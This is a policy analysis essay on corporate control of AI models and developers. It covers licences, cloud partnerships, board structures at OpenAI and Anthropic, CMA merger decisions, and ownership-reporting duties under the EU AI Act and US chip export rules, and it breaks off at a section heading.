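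The venture licenses a copy of TikTok's algorithm from ByteDance, which still owns the intellectual property, according to the Congressional Research Service. In its announcement, quoted in Center for American Progress' *The TikTok deal leaves many questions unanswered*, the venture promises to retrain, test and update the algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. The US companies of TikTok's global business keep e-commerce, advertising and marketing, according to the same announcement. A share register would not show that the venture depends on its former owner for the software that chooses videos and for much of the selling that brings in revenue.

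Whether the licence gives ByteDance control depends on whether ByteDance keeps supplying updates. If it does, it has a regular opportunity to change what Americans see. If it handed over the code once and the venture now maintains it alone, ByteDance has little means of doing so. Markey (2026), a US senator, asked the venture which arrangement applies and who designs and trains each licensed model. He had opposed the app law as rushed, so he is not simply defending it. He wrote that, more than four months after the deal, the venture had disclosed little about its safeguards.

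In his letter, he also questions how much an inspection could find. A Justice Department official told a court in 2024 that TikTok's source code had an estimated two billion lines and that Oracle thought a review would take three years. Even then, reviewers would have to distinguish commercial adjustments from political ones. And if ByteDance sent an urgent security fix, the venture would have to choose between installing it unchecked and leaving users exposed during the review. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot alter it on its own or stop updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property. This appears to conflict with the venture's claim that it updates the algorithm itself, and an outsider can't tell which is right without the text of the licence.

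Two software engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors and a former ByteDance employee have challenged the approval in court as unlawful, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*. They argue that ByteDance's continued ownership of the algorithm violates the law on its face, according to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*. The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners filed too late and had suffered no injury they could sue over. The court referred that request to the judges who will hear the case, which was still open in November 2026. If they dismiss it on either ground, they would not decide what "operational relationship" means.

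The executive branch has relied on the TikTok venture's account of itself. A separate law bans TikTok from government devices. In July 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the ban no longer covers the US version, after the venture's general counsel sent a letter about how the app now works. Vought (2026), in *Rescission of M-23-13*, then told agencies they may use the app. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* objects that ByteDance still owns a significant stake. A more serious weakness is that the evidence came from the venture's own lawyer, who is well placed to describe its contracts but has an incentive to describe them favourably. The public cannot compare the letter with the licence.

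### UK sanctions: what someone could achieve if they chose

The UK's Russia sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and of any company they own or control. A listed person controls a company if they meet either of two tests. The first is mechanical and requires more than 50% of the company's shares or votes, or the right to appoint most of its board. The second is much more open, and is met if it is reasonable to expect that the person could, if they chose and by whatever means, get the company's affairs run as they wish in most cases or in significant respects.

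This covers an oligarch who gave his shares to a relative and still runs the business by telephone. It would also cover power held under a loan, a supply contract or a licence. But the words "if they chose" leave unclear how far a court should go in finding power that someone has never used.

In *Mints*, decided in October 2023, a Russian bank almost wholly owned by the country's central bank was suing members of the Mints family in London. The family argued that President Putin or the central bank's governor, both sanctioned by the UK, controlled the bank. The Court of Appeal agreed that power held through political office can count as control. It accepted that Putin might then control every company in Russia, and said that Parliament or the government would have to fix that problem. The court did not need this point to decide the case, so its view does not bind other judges.

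A month later the High Court took a narrower approach in *Litasco*, which concerned the trading arm of the Russian oil company Lukoil. A customer that owed the trading arm money argued that it could not lawfully pay because Putin or Lukoil's sanctioned former head controlled the seller. The judge held that the test is whether someone has influence now, not whether they might be able to gain it. Putin could perhaps take over Lukoil's affairs, but this did not mean that he already controlled them.

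The government took the narrower view in its guidance of November 2023, which rejected any presumption that an official controls a private company merely because the company is based in a country where the official has a leading role. In 2024 another High Court judge, in *Hellard*, tried to reconcile the cases by distinguishing power that someone already has, whether formal or practical, from power they might acquire later. He found too little evidence that Putin controlled the Russian banks in that case.

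These differences matter to a bank deciding whether to approve a payment. Since 2022 the Treasury has been able to fine firms for breaches they had no reason to suspect. A cautious bank may therefore refuse to deal with a company even if no court would find that anyone controls it, and the company has no quick way to prove the bank wrong.

The disagreement also bears on Anthropic's reason for refusing Chinese-controlled customers, which is that a home government can compel a company to hand over data. If having that power is enough for control, every Chinese-owned reseller is under state control. Under the approach in *Litasco*, showing state control would require evidence that the state already directs the reseller's affairs.

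### The five tests and an AI licence

| Rules | Most useful for finding | Likely to miss | Main cost | Predictability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounting | The party that runs a business it does not own | Power without a financial interest; joint vetoes | Judgement by accountants and auditors | Fairly high for standard structures |
| Broadcasting | A supplier that provides much of a station's output | Influence below 15% | Low for counting hours; high for investigating actual control | High for the percentage, low for actual control |
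| Standard Form 328 | Leverage from contracts, loans and large customers | Domestic parties | Documents and official reviews | High on what to disclose, lower on the outcome |
| App law | Technical ties that remain after a sale | Ties whose terms stay secret | Inspecting code and data flows | Low, since much rests on the president's decision |
| UK sanctions | Informal power of any kind | Little in principle; much if nobody has evidence | Legal advice and refused business | Low |

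To see which of these would work for an AI model, suppose Alder's licence lets Birch hold a copy of the weights and choose its own filters. Alder sends a new version every few months. Birch handles 40% of all requests to the model, provides 30% of Alder's revenue and can veto any other cloud Alder wants to use. Neither owns shares in the other.

An accountant would probably conclude, correctly, that neither firm controls the other, because Birch can't direct Alder's research, hiring or spending. But the first two steps of the accounting method would still be useful if applied to the model instead of the company. The activities that matter would be retraining, filtering, writing standing instructions, choosing customers and cutting off access, and a different firm could be in charge of each. The financial test should not apply to the model, because a firm that can switch off a model for a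 hospital has power over that model even if it earns nothing from doing so.

The broadcasting rule fits more directly than the others, since a station's licensee and its broker are in much the same position as a developer and a cloud provider. Birch would count as having an interest in the model because it handles 40% of requests, and billing records would be enough to prove this. But a share of requests measures use rather than power. A routing service might pass on 40% of requests without being able to change any of them, while a firm with 2% might run the model for a country's courts. The 15% threshold comes from radio, and there is no particular reason to think it is right for AI. A share of requests would work best as a trigger for closer questions.

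Standard Form 328 already has many of those questions. If the word "foreign" were removed, the form would require Alder to report the licence, Birch's 30% of revenue and the veto over other clouds. Alder would have to report the veto even if Birch had never used it, because question 4 covers unused power. This would be the easiest of the five approaches to adopt, because companies would only have to state facts about their own agreements. But they would also have to report many harmless contracts unless the questions were limited to agreements that affect how a model runs or who can use it.

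The app law also raises the question of updates. As long as Birch depends on Alder for new versions, Alder can change the model's behaviour on Birch's computers by changing what it sends. A hidden change would be even harder to find than at TikTok, because model weights contain no readable instructions and a reviewer would have to test the model's behaviour. A ban on continuing ties makes little sense for an ordinary licence, since customers benefit from updates and security fixes. A duty to report who supplies updates and who can refuse them would keep the useful part of the rule.

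The UK test would be a poor basis for routine reports because lawyers could disagree about how it applies. One might say that Birch's veto lets it get its way with Alder "in significant respects", and another that the veto affects only one part of the business. But a test this open is useful to an authority that suspects two firms have written a contract to avoid every specific question, provided the authority can demand the contract and related messages. Without that power, it would have to rely on a letter from Alder's lawyer, much as the Justice Department relied on one from TikTok's lawyer.

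## Control rights in frontier developers' agreements

Alder and Birch are invented, but cloud companies have held rights much like Birch's over real frontier developers. The public knows about these contracts mainly from competition authorities, which can demand documents, and from the companies' filings and announcements.

### What the cloud partnerships contained

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, ordered five companies to provide information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report, the cloud companies received large stakes and rights to some of the developers' revenue. In some cases they also got exclusive or preferential treatment, and could influence the developer through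 board seats or consultation. The agreements left open the possibility that the cloud companies would later buy the developers outright.

These rights give their holders different kinds of power. If a cloud company has a right to be consulted, the developer must listen to its objections but can ignore them. A veto lets the cloud company stop a plan but not impose one of its own. A board observer attends meetings and hears the directors' plans but has no vote. An exclusive right to host a model lets the cloud company keep it off every other cloud. A revenue share gives the cloud company no say over the model, but gives it a reason to use whatever other influence it has.

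Dependence on a supplier can matter as much as any of these rights. FTC staff found that developers had to spend a large part of their partner's investment on that partner's cloud, which the staff called "circular spending". Suppose Birch invests $4 billion in Alder, and Alder promises to spend $3 billion of it on Birch's computers. Alder's engineers write their software for Birch's chips. If Alder leaves, it has to pay for computers it no longer uses and rewrite the software, so Birch can press for favourable terms even without a veto.

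Depending on the partnership, the cloud companies could also see a developer's finances, its customers' usage and technical details of its models, and the two firms could place engineers in each other's offices. All three cloud companies develop their own models, and FTC staff warned that they could use this information to compete with their partners.

To protect trade secrets, the staff combined or anonymised much of what they learned. They also noted that some terms did not apply to every partnership. Their summary therefore shows that these rights existed, but often not which company held them. The confidential documents extend only to September 2024.

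In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, at least six times as much, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). By the time it listed, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, as The Tech Portal reported. Its commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up only about 30% of that total, so no single cloud provider seems to have as much leverage over Anthropic as Microsoft once had over OpenAI.

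Some suppliers still matter more to Anthropic than others. In a funding announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, Anthropic called AWS its primary cloud provider and training partner. It also rents chips from SpaceX, which owns the competing developer xAI. Even with this many suppliers, a shortage of computers can be expensive. According to the German market report *Anthropic-IPO*, Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, and this was the main reason it made an operating loss.

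### Three levels of control in UK merger law

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has the most developed method for deciding how much control such contracts give. It can review a deal that gives one business control over another, and it recognises three levels of control, which the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out:

| Level | What the holder can do | Examples of evidence |
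| --- | --- | --- |
| Material influence | Influence the company's commercial policy, for instance by blocking proposals | A stake above 25%, or sometimes less; a board seat; a supply contract the company depends on |
| Actual ("de facto") control | Determine that policy | A large minority stake when other shareholders rarely vote |
| Majority ("legal") control | Outvote everyone else | More than half of the votes |

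Commercial policy means how a company behaves in its market, including its strategy and goals. Birch's veto over other clouds would probably give it material influence over Alder, because Alder could not choose how to sell its model without Birch's consent. Birch would not have actual control, because it can't make Alder train a particular model or hire a particular chief executive.

In AI cases the CMA looks at computing commitments, distribution agreements and the prospect of further collaboration to assess whether the developer depends on its partner enough for the partner to influence or control the developer's policy. The levels of influence and control have no sharp boundaries between them, and material influence covers everything from a modest say to power just short of control.

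A company that moves up a level of control can trigger a new review, as the law firm Macfarlanes explains. But the CMA can act only if the target has enough UK turnover or the two firms together supply at least 25% of a product or service in the UK. It must also act within four months of the deal closing or the important facts becoming public, whichever is later.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

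On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, without telling Microsoft in advance. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but it had no right to appoint a director, and its voting rights covered only ordinary investor protections.

Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new AI laboratory. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned, and Microsoft publicly confirmed it would hire any of them. On the evening of 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return and that most of the board would be replaced. The published account doesn't show Microsoft using any contractual right during those five days. Microsoft's offer to hire the staff probably helped Altman more than a board seat would have, because it made their threat to leave credible.

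Microsoft's formal board rights were a poor guide to its influence over OpenAI. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board, but it never did. It gave up that right in 2023, the year it invested another $10 billion. After Altman's return, it gained the right to send a non-voting observer, but gave up that right in July 2024.

The CMA began looking into the partnership in December 2023 because it suspected that Microsoft had moved from material influence to actual control. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019. OpenAI at first denied this, but later described Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position. In its published decision, the CMA redacted all five inputs and the description of a right that Microsoft held under OpenAI's company agreement.

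On 5 March 2025 the CMA concluded that Microsoft had a "high level of material influence" over OpenAI but did not control its commercial policy. It had examined Microsoft's investment and role in governance, its supply of computing power, and its rights to use and sell OpenAI's technology. OpenAI chose for itself which models to develop and what research to pursue.

OpenAI's falling dependence on Microsoft for computing was a major factor in the decision. In January 2025 Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply new capacity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI get from other suppliers what Microsoft did not provide. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier of computing for OpenAI's API, but let OpenAI build data centres with other partners, mainly for research and training.

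Since Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, the CMA had no power to review the partnership. It was also too late to review the material influence that Microsoft had acquired in 2019.

Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the decision a sign that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Other critics suspected that the government was pressing regulators to favour economic growth. Microsoft replied that the partnership promoted competition and innovation. The CMA's Joel Bamford said the finding concerned only jurisdiction and did not give the partnership a clean bill of health, according to ITPro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*.

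The decision in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* is open to doubt because the CMA judged the partnership only as it stood in March 2025, after the two companies had loosened it. The decision leaves open whether Microsoft had actual control at some point in 2023 or 2024, and the same approach could let other companies under investigation avoid a review by renegotiating their agreements. The inquiry's dates are a weaker reason for doubt. It formally opened on 4 March and ended the next day, but the CMA had by then been gathering evidence for more than a year, and the critics offered no direct proof of political interference.

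### The CMA's decisions on Anthropic

The CMA closed its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in September 2024 because Anthropic's UK turnover was too low and the two companies' combined share of supply was below 25%. It therefore did not need to decide how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic.

The CMA did address influence in the Google case, which ended that November, and found that Google had not acquired even the lowest level of control. Google's shares carried no voting rights, and Anthropic was free to use other cloud providers and sell through them.

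Anthropic is now far larger, with revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, so it would almost certainly pass the UK turnover test. But the CMA can't reopen an old deal just because the company has grown. It would need a new event that gave Amazon or Google more control, such as an exclusive supply contract.

### The Microsoft–OpenAI licence since April 2026

Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again in October 2025 and in April 2026. Windows Central's *OpenAI ended Microsoft’s exclusivity today* reproduces the terms that the companies announced in April:

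- Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but no longer an exclusive one.
- OpenAI can sell through any cloud, but its products appear first on Microsoft's, unless Microsoft declines to support what they need.
- OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) adds that OpenAI pays 20%, including on sales through Amazon's and Google's clouds. It says the non-exclusive licence starts after 2032, but the companies' own terms are better evidence.

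Microsoft can no longer keep OpenAI's models off other clouds, but its own access to them is more secure. The April amendment removed a clause that would have let OpenAI cut Microsoft off from its technology after building artificial general intelligence. The companies defined this as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

OpenAI is also ending the transfer of its frontier research to Microsoft, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products. Microsoft can therefore keep selling OpenAI's models but will learn less about how to build their successors. The announced terms don't cover whether Microsoft can retrain the models or how it must respond if OpenAI asks it to withdraw one. Those provisions would matter most for determining who could stop a harmful model.

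OpenAI has become an important customer as well as a supplier to Microsoft. It brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Microsoft would lose a lot of money if it cut OpenAI off, which limits the threats it can credibly make. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports a total for the year to June that combines the revenue share with Microsoft's other commercial dealings with OpenAI, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI paid under the revenue share alone.

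It can be hard to tell which version of the agreement is in force. In July 2026, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had revised their partnership "again". The change it describes matches April's amendment, so the article is probably a late account of the same change. A public register of dated contracts would show which version is current.

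### Boards that investors do not choose

At OpenAI and Anthropic, bodies with a small share of the company's value, or none, choose most or all of the directors.

The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the operating company, and its safety and security committee can order the company to halt a model's release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments on these safety powers before they agreed not to oppose OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

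The Foundation may be less independent than its powers suggest, because its board and the company's had almost the same members when the new structure began. Directors would have been voting on their own removal. The events of 2023 also show that the power to choose a chief executive may have little effect when the staff and the main supplier of computing both support someone else.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors and can remove them. It does not manage daily operations, and it is planned to have five independent trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The co-founders' company, Founder LLC, holds 50.1% of the general votes, enough to decide the election of the remaining directors, although the seven founders together own only about 10% of Anthropic, as The Paypers'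 *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports. Founder LLC's votes would not fall if the founders sold their other shares or Anthropic issued new ones, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The Trust was created in 2023, but its appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 2026. The business ethicist Kingston asks whether the Trust really elects a majority and answers "Kinda." After a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees hold a special class of shares that lets them vote on certain matters, mostly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity.

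According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Nasdaq's focus on the Trust also supports the view that Founder LLC is not Anthropic's ultimate parent under New York's ownership rule, though New York need not follow Nasdaq.

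Control of Anthropic will shift again once most founders have left, because Founder LLC's special share will then lapse. A founder's resignation could therefore matter more to a control report than the sale of a large block of shares.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are Class N, which carries almost no votes. When Anthropic listed, it sold another $26 billion of these shares to technology companies, including Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Class N shares turn into ordinary voting shares when their owners sell them, as thezvi explains. A buyer could therefore vote the shares that Amazon cannot.

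### Taking a licence and the staff

A company can also acquire a developer's technology and team without buying the developer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models. Microsoft paid about $650 million, according to press reports. Inflection remained a separate company.

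Google made a similar deal with the chatbot company Character.AI in August 2024, reportedly for about $2.7 billion. It licensed Character.AI's models and hired both founders and part of the research team. Character.AI kept its app but said it would use other developers' models more. Its users could therefore end up talking to a different firm's model even though the app's owner had not changed.

The CMA treated the Inflection deal as a merger because it decided that the team and its know-how amounted to a business that Microsoft had taken over. It then cleared the deal, as it did not expect harm to competition. The CMA could thus review a deal in which Microsoft bought no company, but not Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, in which it had invested more than $13 billion. The difference makes legal sense because Inflection's team came under Microsoft's control on a known date, while Microsoft's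 influence over OpenAI grew over several years.

These deals may not be attempts to avoid scrutiny. A buyer may want only the researchers, and employees are free to change jobs. Hiring a developer's staff gives the new employer no say over how the old company runs its own copy of the model. But the licence can let a second company run the same model and perhaps alter it, so it is the part of the deal that matters most for reporting who controls a deployed model.

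### What ownership reports would have shown

The table shows what a list of owners would have revealed in each case at three common thresholds. The OpenAI row uses the stakes immediately after the October 2025 restructuring.

| Case | 5% | 25% | 50% | Missing from all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Microsoft, the Foundation and SoftBank, at least | Microsoft and the Foundation | Nobody | The Foundation's power over the board; Microsoft's licence and revenue share |
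| Anthropic at its listing, by value | Amazon and Google, at least | Nobody | Nobody | The Trust; Founder LLC; supply contracts |
| Anthropic at its listing, by votes | Founder LLC, at least | Founder LLC | Founder LLC | The Trust; Amazon and Google; supply contracts |
| Inflection and Character.AI | No new owner | No new owner | No new owner | The licence and the loss of the team |

The entries that place Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation above the 25% ownership threshold may already be wrong. If other investors bought new shares equal to 7.5% of the enlarged company, Microsoft's 27% stake would fall just below 25%. New shares equal to 4% would bring the Foundation's 26% stake just below 25%. Neither would lose any of its other rights, but a register that used only a 25% shareholding test would no longer list them.

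At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all share options and similar rights, and Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth more than $100 billion. Each stake was therefore roughly 7% or more of the company, enough to meet a reporting threshold of 5% by value.

The votes row also depends on whether the report may stop at a company or must trace its votes to individuals. Each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority of them decides how it votes, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Multiplying each founder's one-seventh share by Founder LLC's 50.1% of Anthropic's votes gives about 7% each. The majority method gives each founder none, because nobody has a majority in Founder LLC. A register with a 25% threshold for individuals could therefore omit all seven unless it treats them as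 acting together, even though any four of them can decide most shareholder votes.

Asking who can appoint or remove most of the directors, as the UK register does, would work better here than any percentage threshold. It would correctly identify the Foundation at OpenAI and the Trust at Anthropic. It would still miss Microsoft, whose licence gives it rights over OpenAI's models but no say in who sits on the board.

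## Reporting duties along the chain of clouds, resellers and deployers

To find out about a licence like Microsoft's, a regulator needs a rule that follows contracts from one firm to the next. The rule has to settle who asks the next firm, how many links away the questions stop, and who receives the answers. Six sets of requirements do this in different ways:

| Requirements | Who asks or tells | How far they reach | Who receives the information | Ownership |
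| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Model developer tells firms that build on the model | One link at a time | The next firm; regulators on request | None |
| US cloud-customer proposal (2024, not adopted) | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Foreign account holders | Mostly the cloud company or reseller | Owners from 25%, or with substantial control |
| US chip rule (January 2026) | Chip exporter, through the buyer | The buyer's remote users | BIS | Location of the ultimate parent |
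| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Chip supplier, through the data centre | The data centre's customers and some firms they serve | The supplier; BIS on demand | Direct or indirect ownership or control |
| US letters to Anthropic (June 2026) | Anthropic | Every user | Commerce Department | None; nationality instead |
| EU financial-sector register | Banks and other financial firms | Suppliers and important subcontractors | Financial supervisors | Each supplier's ultimate parent |

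Only the financial-sector register makes customers report on their suppliers.

### Roles under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops a model or an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A distributor makes someone else's AI system available in the EU, and a deployer uses a system in its work. The Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also includes the software around it. Its definition of a distributor mentions only systems, so a reseller that passes on bare API access to a model has no obvious role.

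Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a distributor, deployer or other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose, such as judging whether an individual is creditworthy. If Cedar sells a general assistant and Elmfield uses it to assess individual borrowers, Elmfield becomes the provider and must document, test and register the system.

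Cedar then has to give Elmfield the information and technical access it needs, unless Cedar had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Cedar could avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms of sale. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information and access the provider will get. Each agreement covers only the two companies that make it, so Elmfield's agreement with Cedar gives Elmfield no claim on Birch or Alder.

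The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 set a separate test for firms that modify a general-purpose model. Such a firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Alder trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations, Birch would have to use more than 10^26 operations on its modification to become the provider of the modified model.

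If Birch doesn't know Alder's total and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of the 10^25 operations above which the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Birch would then become a provider at about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the other figure. Yet the Act requires Alder to give its training total only to regulators that request it, so Birch may have to negotiate with Alder for the number that determines its legal position.

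Article 53 requires Alder to give certain information to firms that build the model into their systems. The information covers what the model can and cannot do, acceptable uses, licence terms, input and output formats, how to integrate the model, and the kinds of data used in training. Regulators can also ask how Alder distributes the model. Alder could probably answer "through an API and cloud marketplaces" without naming the clouds. In the other direction, a deployer that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell the provider first, then the distributor and the authorities.

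No firm in this chain has to name its owners. The EU's database of high-risk systems records the provider's name, address and contact details. An authority might look into ownership after a breach, because the maximum fine can depend on worldwide turnover and the authority could try to count the whole corporate group's.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American companies that rent out computing power to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. A corporate customer would have had to name its beneficial owners, identified by a test like the one in the Corporate Transparency Act. The cloud company would also have recorded how the customer paid and which internet addresses it used.

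The proposal would have allowed US cloud companies to use a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own customer identification programme, and would have required them to drop any that did not. The cloud company or the reseller would have kept customers' details. The department would have received a yearly certificate describing the programme, and a report whenever a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

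Even this proposal would probably have missed most users of frontier models, because it defined a cloud service as one on which customers can run software they choose. That definition covers renting a thousand chips to train a model, but not just sending requests to Alder's model.

Public comments closed in April 2024, and no final rule has followed. The reports on model training lost their legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The identification duty rested on a January 2021 order, so the department could still have adopted that part.

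### Remote users on a chip licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now collects some information about cloud users through its export licences. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers case by case whether to allow exports to China and Macau of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which it previously presumed it would refuse. An exporter that wants case-by-case review must list the buyer's intended remote users who are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or who have an ultimate parent headquartered in one of those places.

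Suppose an exporter wants to sell chips to a Chinese data-centre company. The exporter asks the company who will rent the chips and sends the list to BIS. A Paris subsidiary of a Chinese retailer belongs on the list because its parent is Chinese, but an independent French company does not. The rule's text requires the users' names but not the parent's name or the size of its stake, so BIS would learn that the Paris company is a remote user but might have to work out who controls it.

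The list also covers only those who rent the chips. If a Chinese developer rents them to run a model for a million people, only the developer appears on the list. For the rest of the chain, the rule relies on promises. The exporter must verify that the buyer will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission, or give military users and other barred parties remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. It is hard to see how an exporter could check this after delivery, since a buyer can copy the weights without the exporter noticing.

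BIS expected the change to bring in 100 more applications a year and 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but it is hardly enough to question a data centre's customers about their parent companies.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The January rule applies when chips go to China or Macau. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a 2023 licence requirement already covered chips sent to the overseas subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. But Chinese companies could also rent chips in Malaysia or Singapore without having them shipped, and US law was unclear about whether this needed a licence.

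The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) covers remote rentals of advanced chips once a foreign data centre gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance".

The unit is the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform each second at its peak, in trillions, doubled because each step is two operations, then multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives roughly 15,800 units. Four racks of Nvidia's newer GB300 system are enough to exceed the limit, by the estimates in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

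This is a low limit for a rule about advanced models. It equals about 760 H100s, which even at their theoretical peak would take more than four years to reach the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations. The same chips could run a finished model for many users. The limit will therefore cover many companies that run or fine-tune models but could not train a frontier model on the capacity they rent.

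An operator can't stay below the limit by splitting chips between sites, because the rule combines the capacity of linked data centres that share work as one unit. It is less clear whether it also combines different customers' shares. The bureau's preamble refers to computing power for "an entity", while National Law Review's account of the operative text refers to companies in the plural. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit only if their shares were combined.

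### Customers of customers

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the preamble extends the rule to computing power for a customer outside the restricted countries if that customer trains models for a restricted company, helps to train them, or provides models to one. Suppose a Malaysian data centre rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean start-up with local owners, and the start-up sells access to its model to a Chinese retailer. To judge whether it needs a licence, the chip supplier would need to know about the retailer, which is three links away. The passage doesn't make clear whether all 1,000 chips count or only the share that serves the retailer.

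A cloud company that runs Alder's model in a foreign data centre faces the same problem. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't exempt foreign data centres run by US companies. If "providing" a model includes selling access to it through an API, the cloud company has reason to find out which of its API customers have Chinese parent companies. A chip rule could therefore lead to ownership checks on customers who only use a model.

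The data centre's checks on ownership and control are also broader than the licence requirement, whose wording refers only to headquarters. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singaporean customer, the checks should find the investor, but the customer may not need a licence. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) treats ownership or control as enough to trigger the licence requirement. Holland & Knight is more cautious, suggesting only that the rule's use of "ultimate parent" appears broad enough to include control.

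If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then clear up the doubt or get a licence. The suspended Affiliates Rule treats unknown stakes similarly. A data centre could therefore lose its next delivery of chips if a reseller keeps its customers secret. But a false but plausible answer from a customer does not trigger the presumption unless something else makes the supplier suspicious.

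### Where the answers go

Most of this information never reaches BIS. The supplier collects records of the data centre's checks and has to produce them if BIS asks.

Regular reports come mainly from another part of the rule, which requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files a monthly report. According to National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the number and performance of the chips. BIS will therefore get its most regular ownership data about recipients it considers low-risk.

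Data centres that exclusively serve "commercial recommender systems", which rank products or content for users, can also avoid the licence if the supplier reports the arrangement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the report must list the customer, the computing power provided and the checks performed. Katten also warns that the preamble seems to require a licence for some of these data centres after 90 days.

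For other data centres that already served restricted companies above the limit, the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. It is too early to tell how many will apply and how many will stop serving those companies instead.

The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has not left the country. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia without triggering it. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have required the American cloud company to identify such a customer and its owners.

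### Doubts about the remote-access rule

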